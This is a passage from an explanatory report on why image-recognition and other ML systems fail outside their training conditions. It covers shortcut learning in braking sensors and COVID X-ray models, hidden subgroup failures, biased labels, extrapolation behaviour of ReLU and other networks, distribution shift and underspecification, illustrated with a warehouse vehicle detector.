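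Road tests have found a similar failure, this time with reflective clothing. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes night trials by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, in which three cars with automatic braking approached an adult dummy at 25 mph. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, arranged like those on road workers' clothing. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run across all the outfits. The institute doesn't know why the two cars failed. Their training images may have included few reflective strips, or glare may have interfered with the sensors. The CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-best rating, in the night version of the institute's standard test, which could not have revealed the problem because its dummies always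 wear black shirts and blue trousers.

The best-documented shortcuts come from medicine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained networks to recognise the disease in chest X-rays, using positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system. The 408 positive X-rays, from 262 patients, came from a public repository of images taken from journal figures and websites. The 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single US hospital. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

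DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to find out what the networks were using. Radiographers place small markers on X-rays to show left and right, and the marker style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the positive image's marker and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Simpler networks lost as much performance as complex ones. The loss also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so mild cases with normal-looking lungs do not explain it.

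DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on Spanish images alone, using 1,596 positives and 96,270 negatives. These networks also performed poorly on the other dataset, so taking positives and negatives from the same region was not enough to remove the shortcuts. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of disease. That estimate is less certain than the result of the marker experiment, because they added up losses and suspected shortcuts without measuring each one's share.

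Later researchers have tried to find shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative images better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular open dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It can detect only the kinds of shortcut its networks were built to find. In 2025, developers released AutoQC, a free set of tools that screens large X-ray collections and flags images for manual review. The developers warn in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* that adding data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning.

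### What an average conceals

Failures can also stay hidden when the test does contain the difficult cases. Suppose crouching workers make up 2 percent of the people in the warehouse test, and the detector misses 30 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. The overall miss rate is 0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.58 percent, which passes a limit of 2 percent, but crouching workers account for 38 percent of all misses. A detector that missed half of the crouching workers would still pass, with an overall miss rate of 1.98 percent.

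The average miss rate can also improve while the danger to crouching workers grows. If retraining raises the miss rate for crouching workers to 50 percent but halves it to 0.5 percent for everyone else, the overall rate falls from 1.58 to 1.49 percent. The overall rate also depends on the share of workers who crouch. At a site where 10 percent do, the original detector would miss 3.9 percent of people overall, almost twice the limit, even though its miss rate for each group is unchanged.

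The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports tests in which the combined results hid one car's failure. The association drove each of four recent cars at a dummy at night, at 40 km/h, five times with the dummy in ordinary clothing and five times with it in high-visibility clothing. Together, the cars did slightly better with high-visibility clothing, avoiding the dummy in 13 of 20 runs compared with 12 of 20. But the Honda Accord went from two successes to none, and it neither warned nor braked in the high-visibility runs, while the Chevrolet Malibu went from one success to three. Five runs are too few to say much about an individual car's success rate, though the Accord's complete lack of response is harder to dismiss.

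High accuracy can hide a model's failure to detect rare hazards. *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (2026) tested an image-based aid that warns pedestrians of hazards. Its accuracy was highest for stairs, at 95 percent. But its F1 score for stairs, which combines the share of real stairs it finds with the share of its stair warnings that are right, was only 0.18 out of 1. The model mostly reported that there were no stairs, which is usually true. If stairs appeared in one image in twenty, a program that always answered "no" would also be 95 percent accurate. The aid found only 17 percent of construction zones.

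*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) made hidden subgroups a prominent concern in medical imaging. The team examined a network that looked for collapsed lungs in the same US X-ray collection that later supplied the COVID-19 negatives. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test images for drains and found an AUC of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without.

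Eighty percent of the collapsed-lung cases in the test already had a drain, so the average score mostly reflected patients who had been treated. The network scored 0.94 on those patients but only 0.77 on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. The published overall score does not quite match these figures, since their weighted average would be about 0.91 if all three scores used the same negative images, but this discrepancy is small compared with the gap between the subgroups.

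The same team studied a hip-fracture network with an almost perfect overall AUC of 0.994. The network detected 98.1 percent of all fractures, but only 90.0 percent of subtle ones and 91.1 percent of those in the neck of the femur. Neither subgroup had an equivalent of the chest drain. Subtle fractures were hard to recognise, and femoral neck fractures were fairly rare, at 13 percent of cases. Poor performance on a subgroup therefore doesn't establish that the model uses a shortcut.

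### Labels that measure the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs, and the health systems treated this prediction as a measure of need. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital with their later health records. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, about 26 percent more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

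The bias arose because the program used cost as the label for illness. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because of unequal access to care, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were. A developer who tested the program against actual costs could get good results and never notice the problem. The statistical bias was also unfair, and a larger sample would not have corrected it. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

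According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure. This is unusually strong evidence for a remedy. The remedy required no new type of model, but it did depend on having illness records to check the cost records against.

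Ordinary labelling errors can also concentrate in one subgroup. In a public collection of bone and joint X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported that 92 percent of fractures were labelled "abnormal", but only 60 percent of cases of degenerative joint disease were. A network trained on those labels scored 0.91 overall and 0.76 on the joint disease. They suspected that radiologists leave unimportant findings out of their reports, and they thought this failure would rarely matter to patients. In a warehouse, the labels could similarly omit half-hidden workers. Assessors should have a second team label a sample from scratch, because a detector's agreement with faulty labels is no evidence of safety.

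### Pedestrians by age, skin tone and posture

Studies of pedestrian detectors first focused on demographic groups. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported clearly worse performance on children. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found that detectors did worse on people with darker skin in a large US driving dataset, and that neither time of day nor occlusion explained the difference.

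The finding about children has held up better. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images in which two annotators had labelled pedestrians' apparent age and gender. On average, the detectors missed 43.89 percent of children and 23.75 percent of adults, and all eight did significantly worse on children. But children made up only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels, so the overall miss rate would be about 24.3 percent, barely above the rate for adults.

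For skin tone, Li and colleagues used the same US dataset as Wilson and colleagues and found an average gap of 0.44 percentage points, which was not significant. That average combines opposite results. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.17 to 3.90 points. Three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people slightly more often, though none of those gaps was significant. Li and colleagues also excluded small and heavily hidden pedestrians. The two studies therefore don't support a general claim that detectors are worse, or equally good, on darker skin, because the result depends on the detector and on which pedestrians the researchers count.

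Averages also hid a gender gap in detection at night. By day, the detectors' miss rates for men and women differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. At night, they missed 36.57 percent of women and 33.20 percent of men. A developer who checked gender and lighting separately would have found no significant gender gap overall and generally worse detection after dark.

More recent work has examined posture, which matters directly in a warehouse. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The dataset gives the positions of 17 points on each body, so a program can calculate whether the knees and elbows are bent, and annotators don't have to judge posture by eye. With a score threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 22.47 percent. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people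 with straight, closed legs than for people who appeared to be walking, and 6.3 percentage points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind. People seen from the side are often crossing the vehicle's path.

Hidden body parts mattered more. When an object or another person hid a hip, knee or ankle, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher on average, compared with 12.2 points for the arms and shoulders. A pallet hides the lower body of a worker standing behind it in the same way.

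These results also weaken the usual explanation that detectors fail on whatever is rare. People with straight elbows were three times as common in the test data as people with bent elbows, yet the detectors missed them 4.9 points more often. The test data doesn't show how common each pose was in the various training sets, but a straight-armed figure may have a less distinctive outline. Similarly, Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children occupy fewer pixels. In that case, a higher-resolution camera might help more than extra photographs of children. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would help separate the explanations.

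The gap between subgroups also depends on the detector's threshold. For one general-purpose detector, the gap for people with closed legs grew from 4.6 points with no threshold to 15.7 points with a threshold of 0.75. A site manager who raises the warehouse vehicle's threshold to prevent needless stops may therefore put some workers at much greater risk than others.

### Searching for weak subgroups

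The most direct remedy is subgroup testing. Developers decide in advance which groups matter, label the test images by group, and set a maximum miss rate for each. If the warehouse team had applied its 2 percent limit to crouching workers separately, the detector would have failed the test. Subgroup testing is still not routine. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a 2026 review of medical systems that combine several types of data, notes that most studies report only aggregate results.

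Subgroup testing cannot reveal failures in a group that nobody labelled. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that sorting cases by recorded attributes misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that hospitals do not record. In a warehouse, such a property might be a slight blur from a worn camera mount. Small groups also give imprecise results. The hip-fracture test contained only 38 subtle fractures, so one more miss would have lowered the result by almost three percentage points. Groups shrink quickly as attributes are combined, yet these overlapping groups may need the most attention. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, a 2026 article on medical AI, cites evidence that X-ray models miss diagnoses more often in underserved patients, and more often still in those with several overlapping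 disadvantages. Testing hundreds of small groups does not solve the problem on its own, because some will look weak by chance.

An auditor can instead start from the errors, as the radiologist did with the chest drains. This doesn't require a list of groups, but somebody has to recognise the pattern, and a rare group may produce only one or two errors. The method also works only if the test set contains the failure, so an auditor could not discover the missed lorry driver from images in which everyone wears a vest.

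Testing at a new site can reveal that a model relies on a correlation that held only at the old one. The National Academies report that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines, and that systems for diagnosing pneumonia and retinal disease perform poorly on data from different hospitals. But a model can pass the new test and still rely on a shortcut if the same correlation holds at both sites. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets, and a network could use either one in place of signs of disease if it correlated with the diagnosis in both. Likewise, the faulty detector would pass a test at a second warehouse with the same vest rule. The choice of site matters more than the number of sites, and developers should look for places where the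 suspected correlation doesn't hold.

When no such place exists, developers can edit images. They might take 500 pictures of workers, digitally remove the vests or replace the aisle in the background, and compare the detector's scores before and after. Because only one feature changes, a large fall in the score is good evidence that the detector depends on it. Editing can itself leave traces that affect the score, so DeGrave and colleagues also swapped random patches. Where it is safe, developers can avoid this problem by changing the real clothes on a dummy. Both methods test only the features that developers think to change.

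Automatic search is meant to remove this dependence on human foresight. A trained network converts each image into a list of numbers before giving its answer, and a clustering program can group images whose numbers are similar. Developers then inspect the groups with the highest error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the collapsed-lung images. Chest drains appeared in 17 percent of the high-error group and 84 percent of the low-error group, so the search would have pointed a reviewer towards the problem. It failed on the bone and joint X-rays, where metal hardware was about as common in one group (29 percent) as in the other (26 percent).

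*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* gives one reason why more advanced versions can also fail. Training tends to make a network discard details that seem irrelevant to its task, and those details may be what the weak cases have in common. If blur makes a crouching worker look like a sack, the network's numbers for that image may resemble those for sacks and carry no trace of the blur. In that case, a clustering program that works from those numbers cannot detect the blur.

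### Correcting the bias, and whether it lasts

Once developers know of a weak group, they can collect more examples of it or give the existing ones more weight in training. If crouching workers make up 2 percent of the examples, they have little influence on the average error in ordinary training. Counting each of those examples 49 times gives them as much influence as all the others together. GroupDRO, a well-known method, trains the model to reduce the error of whichever group is currently doing worst. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), such methods assume that developers know the groups or can approximate them. Some newer methods need fewer group labels, for example because they give more weight to difficult examples. This is risky because an example can be difficult when its label is wrong.

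Reweighting cannot supply missing information. If everyone in the dataset wears a vest, the developers have no examples of people without one to weight. The early COVID-19 datasets had a similar defect, because every positive image came from one source and every negative image from the other. DeGrave and colleagues note that this also rules out a popular family of methods that train a model to ignore where an image came from, because in such data a model that ignores the source must also ignore the diagnosis. When there are very few examples, such as fifteen pictures of crouching workers, a heavily weighted model may also memorise them, because counting each picture a thousand times adds no new ones.

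Changes that help one group can harm another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared a general-purpose detector before and after extra training on pedestrian images. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for pedestrians with closed legs fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between side and back views widened from 7.7 to 11.5. Although the extra training was not designed to correct bias, the result is a good reason to repeat every subgroup test after a bias correction.

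Developers can instead make the shortcut less useful through image augmentation, which means randomly changing the training images. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that augmentation improved fairness in medical models and made it harder for them to detect patients' race. It suits cases where developers can vary the misleading feature without destroying the useful one. For example, randomly recolouring vests is easy, but blurring away a stripe may also blur the worker.

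A correction that closes a gap between demographic groups on the original data may not work at a new site, so developers need to measure the gap on both original and external data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for such gaps on data like the training data and on external test sets. They studied models for X-rays, skin images and eye images, and used six chest X-ray datasets from around the world.

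A correction fitted to local conditions can fail at another site. Suppose crouching workers at the first warehouse are nearly always in dim aisles, and reweighting makes the detector accept weaker evidence of a person in dim light. The miss rate for crouching workers falls, and the detector passes the subgroup test. At a second warehouse, the low shelves where workers crouch are brightly lit, so the correction doesn't help detect them. The developers would have to repeat the subgroup test at the second warehouse, with enough crouching workers in it, before relying on the correction there.

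## Extrapolation: what it means and how trained models behave there

When a detector scores an image unlike any in its training data, the score depends on the mathematics of the network as well as on the training examples. Some published results on how networks behave far from their training data seem to contradict each other, and researchers also disagree about which inputs count as extrapolation.

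### Hull, density and operating conditions

Under one geometric definition, a model interpolates when a new input falls inside the convex hull of the training points and extrapolates when it falls outside. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, and a shape is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

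*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation as making a prediction for an input outside the support of the training distribution, which is the region where training examples can occur. Engineers rarely know this region exactly, so they estimate how densely the examples fill each part of the input space and treat the sparse parts as outside it.

Safety engineers can also draw the boundary at the operational design domain, which would exclude an image of an unlit yard.

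These definitions can give different answers for the same input. Suppose the developers filmed people only 2 to 4 metres away in aisles lit at 100 lux, and 10 to 12 metres away in a hall lit at 500 lux. A person 7 metres away in 300 lux is inside the hull, halfway between the two groups, but no training image is close to those conditions. *Everything all at once* (2025) warns that regions inside a hull may contain little or no data. A person 12.1 metres away in the 500-lux hall is outside the hull but closely resembles many training examples. Both people are inside an operational design domain that permits all lit indoor areas. An input can also be well covered by data but outside the domain, for example if the developers filmed while moving at 3 metres a second and the approved limit is 2.

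Density is the most useful of these definitions for judging evidence, because it concerns whether the developers had similar examples. The operational design domain determines whether the vehicle may operate. Density requires a measure of closeness, and *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that there is no unique measure. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the training data. For example, if training light levels average 400 lux, then 600 lux is two standard deviations away when the standard deviation is 100 lux, but ten away when it is 20 lux.

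### Why almost every new image is outside the hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that the hull definition makes nearly every prediction about an image an extrapolation. An input is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in at least one direction. There are few independent ways to be extreme in two dimensions, but even a 100 by 100 pixel greyscale image has 10,000 dimensions, and a new image will almost always be extreme in some combination of them.

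According to a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the convex hull of a dataset only if the dataset has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. The formula holds in the limit of many dimensions, but it gives a rough idea of how fast the required number grows, from about a thousand points for 30 dimensions to 11 trillion for 100.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested standard image collections, because real images are not spread evenly through a ball. In one test, they took the 512 numbers that a trained network computes from each image and kept a few at random. With 10 numbers, 90 percent of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 numbers, 26 percent did, and with 30, only 1 percent did.

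Since networks often classify such images well, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a model will work, and they hoped for a better geometric definition. A safety engineer can't use the hull to decide when a vehicle should stop, because the vehicle would never move. An image of a worker in an ordinary vest under good light is outside the hull, and so is an image of a worker in a silver cold-store suit that appears nowhere in the data.

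Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had drawn the hull in the wrong space. A second network compressed the 128 numbers in a classifier's last hidden layer to 8 or even 4, with little loss of accuracy, and in that smaller space nearly all test images fell inside the hull. Closeness to training examples still predicted accuracy better than hull membership did, which counts against using the hull as a safety criterion. The experiments used fairly simple networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, so they don't show how well the compression would work for a warehouse camera.

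The convex hull of the training data remains practical for components with few inputs, though engineers still have to check for gaps in the data inside it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the hull's use as a limit on where to trust a neural network back to 1994, but notes that it may be too conservative in high dimensions.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Extrapolation concerns a single input, and distribution shift the data as a whole. Kinds of shift differ in which probabilities involving the input x and the right answer y change.

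In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between input and answer, P(y|x), stays the same. If a warehouse installs dimmer lamps, the images get darker, but a picture of a person still shows a person. Covariate shift does not always require the model to extrapolate. If the training data contain plenty of dim images, only their proportion has changed, and the problem is a skewed sample.

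Label shift changes the class frequencies, P(y), but not the appearance of each class, P(x|y). Suppose people appear in 1 percent of frames, and the detector finds 98 percent of them and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of empty frames. In 10,000 frames it gives 98 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about half of its alarms are correct. In a busy season, with people in 10 percent of frames, it gives 980 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so about 92 percent are correct. The miss rate is still 2 percent, but the number of frames with a missed person rises from 2 to 20.

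In concept shift, the relation P(y|x) itself changes. For example, a vehicle braking from speed v at constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 2 m/s and a deceleration of 1 m/s², that is 2 m. If a worn brake reduces the deceleration to 0.8 m/s², the distance becomes 2.5 m. A model trained before the wear to predict stopping distance from speed is now wrong even at speeds well within its training range, and comparing speeds from before and after the wear would not reveal the problem.

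### A stopping distance beyond the data

Training data alone cannot determine what a model should predict outside the range they cover. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π the two differ by less than 0.01, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, call extrapolation ill-posed in general for this reason. A network's predictions outside the training range often follow a pattern, whether or not anyone can guarantee that they are right.

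Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner. A ReLU network approximates a curve with short straight pieces, and training places the corners where the data bend. Beyond the data, training has nothing to fit, so the last piece tends to continue in a straight line.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle has a second learned component that predicts stopping distance from speed, and the controller uses the prediction to set how far ahead it checks for people. The vehicle decelerates at 1 metre per second squared, so its stopping distance from speed v is v²/2, and the component has learned this exactly for speeds up to 2 metres a second. At 2 metres a second, the stopping distance is 2 metres and is rising by 2 metres for each extra metre per second. If the component continues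 along that slope, it predicts 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 metres at 4 metres a second, but the true distance is 8. If the controller brakes when a person is 6 metres away, the vehicle will still be moving at 2 metres a second when it reaches them.

At a speed v above 2 metres a second, the error is (v − 2)²/2 metres. It is only 2 centimetres at 2.2 metres a second but 8 metres at 6 metres a second, so a trial just beyond the training data could easily give the developers false reassurance.

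Xu and colleagues proved that the slope of certain ReLU networks settles to a constant along any straight path outward from the origin of the input space. The remaining deviation shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. The proof covers two-layer networks with infinitely wide layers, trained with squared error and infinitely small steps. In experiments with other depths and widths, straight lines accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in predictions outside the training data, often from very close to its edge.

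These networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but they extrapolated linear functions well when the training data covered all directions from the origin. Developers can sometimes exploit this by changing the input. For example, if they supply v² instead of v, the stopping distance becomes a straight line, which a ReLU network is much more likely to continue correctly. This works only if they know the formula, so it doesn't help with recognising people.

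Other networks extrapolate differently. Marinho Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on x² between −3 and 3. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although x² is 36 at x = 6. Many modern language models use GELU, a smoother relative of the ReLU that is flat on one side and nearly straight on the other. Yet 14 of 15 trained GELU networks grew without limit on both sides. At x = 200, one of them returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

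Dakhmouche and Gorji proved that networks with sigmoid or similar tanh units and a single input approach a constant exponentially fast outside the training interval. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, can also keep outputs bounded. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such step keeps the expected output of infinitely wide networks trained to convergence within a limit for every possible input. Without this step, some training sets lead to ReLU networks whose outputs grow without limit.

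Ordinary networks with layer normalisation explained 50 percent of the variation in a measure of protein structure when tested on proteins larger than any in the training data. Networks without it explained 31 percent, although the two kinds did about equally well on smaller proteins.

A bounded output is useful when the danger comes from extreme values, such as a huge voltage sent to a robot arm. But it can still be inaccurate, as Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge. If the stopping-distance component levelled off at 2 metres, its prediction at 4 metres a second would be 6 metres too short, three times the error of the straight line. Marinho Rocha and colleagues add that people may be less suspicious of a plausible constant than of a prediction that grows absurdly large.

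### Rising confidence

A classifier usually turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends on the gaps between scores. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 88 percent, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995 percent. As the input moves outward, the scores in a ReLU network eventually follow straight lines with different slopes, so the gap keeps growing.

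Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100 percent as its input grows without limit in almost any direction. The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any of the network's linear regions, which is nearly always true. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly apply to a camera.

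Experiments suggest that the problem persists within that limit. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9 percent confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the median factor was 8.1. When they cut the pixel values back to the valid range, the network was still more than 95 percent confident on 99.9 percent of the images. The warehouse detector could be similarly confident that nobody is there.

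### Reversion to a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the opposite pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards the single answer that would minimise average training error if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, that answer gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. The pattern appeared across eight image and text datasets, three ways of measuring error and two families of network.

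Kang and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match the patterns a network's weights respond to less closely, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants added at each layer. Together, these often come close to the best constant answer. Kang and colleagues proved parts of this account for simplified ReLU networks. Their experiments concern covariate shift with high-dimensional inputs. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and do not know exactly when engineers can rely on this behavior.

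*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a similar result for models that predict from tables of data. Under its assumptions, these models give the same prediction for all sufficiently distant inputs, though the paper presents this as the limit of a trend, not a description of any experiment.

Reverting to a constant can be dangerous. If people appear in 1 percent of the image regions used for training, the best constant score for a person is about 0.01. If the detector reverts to that score for the silver suit, the score is far below the threshold of 0.5, so the vehicle drives on.

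Developers can sometimes train a network so that the constant output it reverts to is a safer one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, naming any particular class earns −3.5 on average, so a network that reverts to predicting average rewards declines to answer. These networks declined more often as the images became less like the training images, whereas standard classifiers almost never did.

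For the warehouse, the developers might assign +1 to driving on when the aisle is clear, −1,000 to driving on when someone is there, and 0 to stopping. If someone is present in 1 percent of cases, driving on has an average reward of −9.01, so reversion would make the vehicle stop. But the vehicle would still drive on if the network misclassified the silver suit as packaging with high confidence, so it also needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

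### Whether the results conflict

Hein and Kang studied different ways of moving away from the data. In Hein and colleagues' theorem, the scores grow as an input's size increases without limit in a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of ordinary-sized inputs, for example by rotating digits or replacing photographs with sketches, which weakened the signal inside the network.

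Hein and colleagues' own measurements fit both results. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95 percent on ordinary test images and 80 percent on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. Confidence fell, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but a network that ignored its input would have had a confidence of about 10 percent, so a partial reversion can still leave a prediction far too confident.

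The straight-line extrapolation described by Xu and colleagues is also compatible with reversion to a constant. Marinho Rocha and colleagues associate unlimited growth with networks that predict an unbounded quantity from a few inputs and have no normalisation layers. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that with very many inputs, even a ReLU network may stay nearly constant at moderate input sizes, and that many unfamiliar inputs fall in that range. These findings are not enough to predict the score for a particular image of the silver suit. The image may be so far from the training data that the test results don't apply, but still too close for the network to show any of these limiting behaviours.

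### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting tests extrapolation on a large scale outside the laboratory, because AI models trained on a few decades of past weather sometimes have to forecast events that break the records in that data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a comparison for 2018 and 2020 in which AI models mostly beat a leading physics-based forecast overall but did worse than it on record-breaking events. The researchers who ran the comparison attributed this to the AI models' limited ability to extrapolate.

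Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, dispute that explanation. The AI models in such comparisons gave a single forecast, close to the average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect average looks too low on days selected because they turned out extreme. Suppose a forecast is 39°C and the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere from 37 to 41°C. The forecast is right on average across all days, but it is 1.5 degrees too low on average for days above 40°C.

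They therefore tested four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes, and scored both false alarms and missed records. For weather in 2022, these systems beat the physics-based equivalent on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length and margin. For heat, the advantage grew as the records became more extreme, partly because the physics-based system predicted extreme records too often. For wind, the advantage shrank with more extreme records and longer forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) also found that AI systems forecast record heat better, but did not rule out limits on extrapolation.

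These results are good evidence against a general rule that AI forecasts fail on record-breaking weather. They are weaker evidence that the models can extrapolate, because the records are local. A temperature of 41°C may be new for one town in April but common elsewhere, so a global training set may contain many examples of similar weather.

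## Why behaviour outside the training conditions is hard to prove

Suppose the warehouse developers want to prove that their detector will find a worker in a silver cold-store suit, although nobody in their data wears one. A short argument suggests that they cannot do it with the data they have:

1. A test supports claims about the conditions it samples.
2. The test did not sample conditions outside the data.
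3. A claim about those conditions therefore needs an added assumption.
4. The existing data cannot confirm that assumption.

The argument does not establish whether the detector would find the worker. Each premise is roughly right, but the exceptions give developers some room to make progress.

### What a passed test establishes

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a network's error rate as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. Each input's probability is the chance that it comes up in use, and the probabilities of all possible inputs form the operational profile. This error rate is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in the safety standard IEC 61508, so that probability has no definite value until somebody states the profile.

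If the test's profile gives silver suits a probability of zero, they add nothing to the measured miss rate, whether the detector finds all of the people wearing them or none. If 5 percent of the people at a new site wear them, they could add between 0 and 5 percentage points to the miss rate there. The test therefore supports a claim only about the profile it used, and only if the developers drew the test images independently from that profile.

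Whether the test sampled a condition depends on how people describe that condition. A worker in a silver suit is also an upright adult in good light, and the test included thousands of those. The second description leaves out clothing, so a developer who relies on it to claim that the test covered the worker is assuming that clothing doesn't affect the detector, which is the point in dispute.

Adding one rule to the approved detector shows why the claim needs an assumption. The rule gives a score of zero to any image region that is mostly silver. No test image contains such a region, so the altered detector gets the same result as the original on every test image, but it misses every silver suit. The developers cannot tell from the test score alone which of the two detectors they have. Nobody would write such a rule on purpose, and a reviewer could find it in the code, but training can produce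 similar differences without anybody writing them.

### Models that differ only outside the test

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. A number called the random seed fixes those choices, so changing it produces a model with different weights.

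Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies were about 75.9 percent accurate on the ordinary test, with a spread of only about 0.11 percentage points. On stress tests, which alter the images, their accuracies varied much more. Ten networks that assess photographs of the retina also diverged on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

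A developer who trains one network gets one of these copies, and the ordinary test gives little indication of which. Suppose ten versions of the warehouse detector each miss about 1 percent of people in the ordinary test but between 5 and 60 percent of people in silver suits. Choosing the version with the best ordinary score is then close to choosing at random for detecting people in silver suits. A stress test with silver suits would show which version detects them best, but the versions could still differ on people wrapped in foil blankets.

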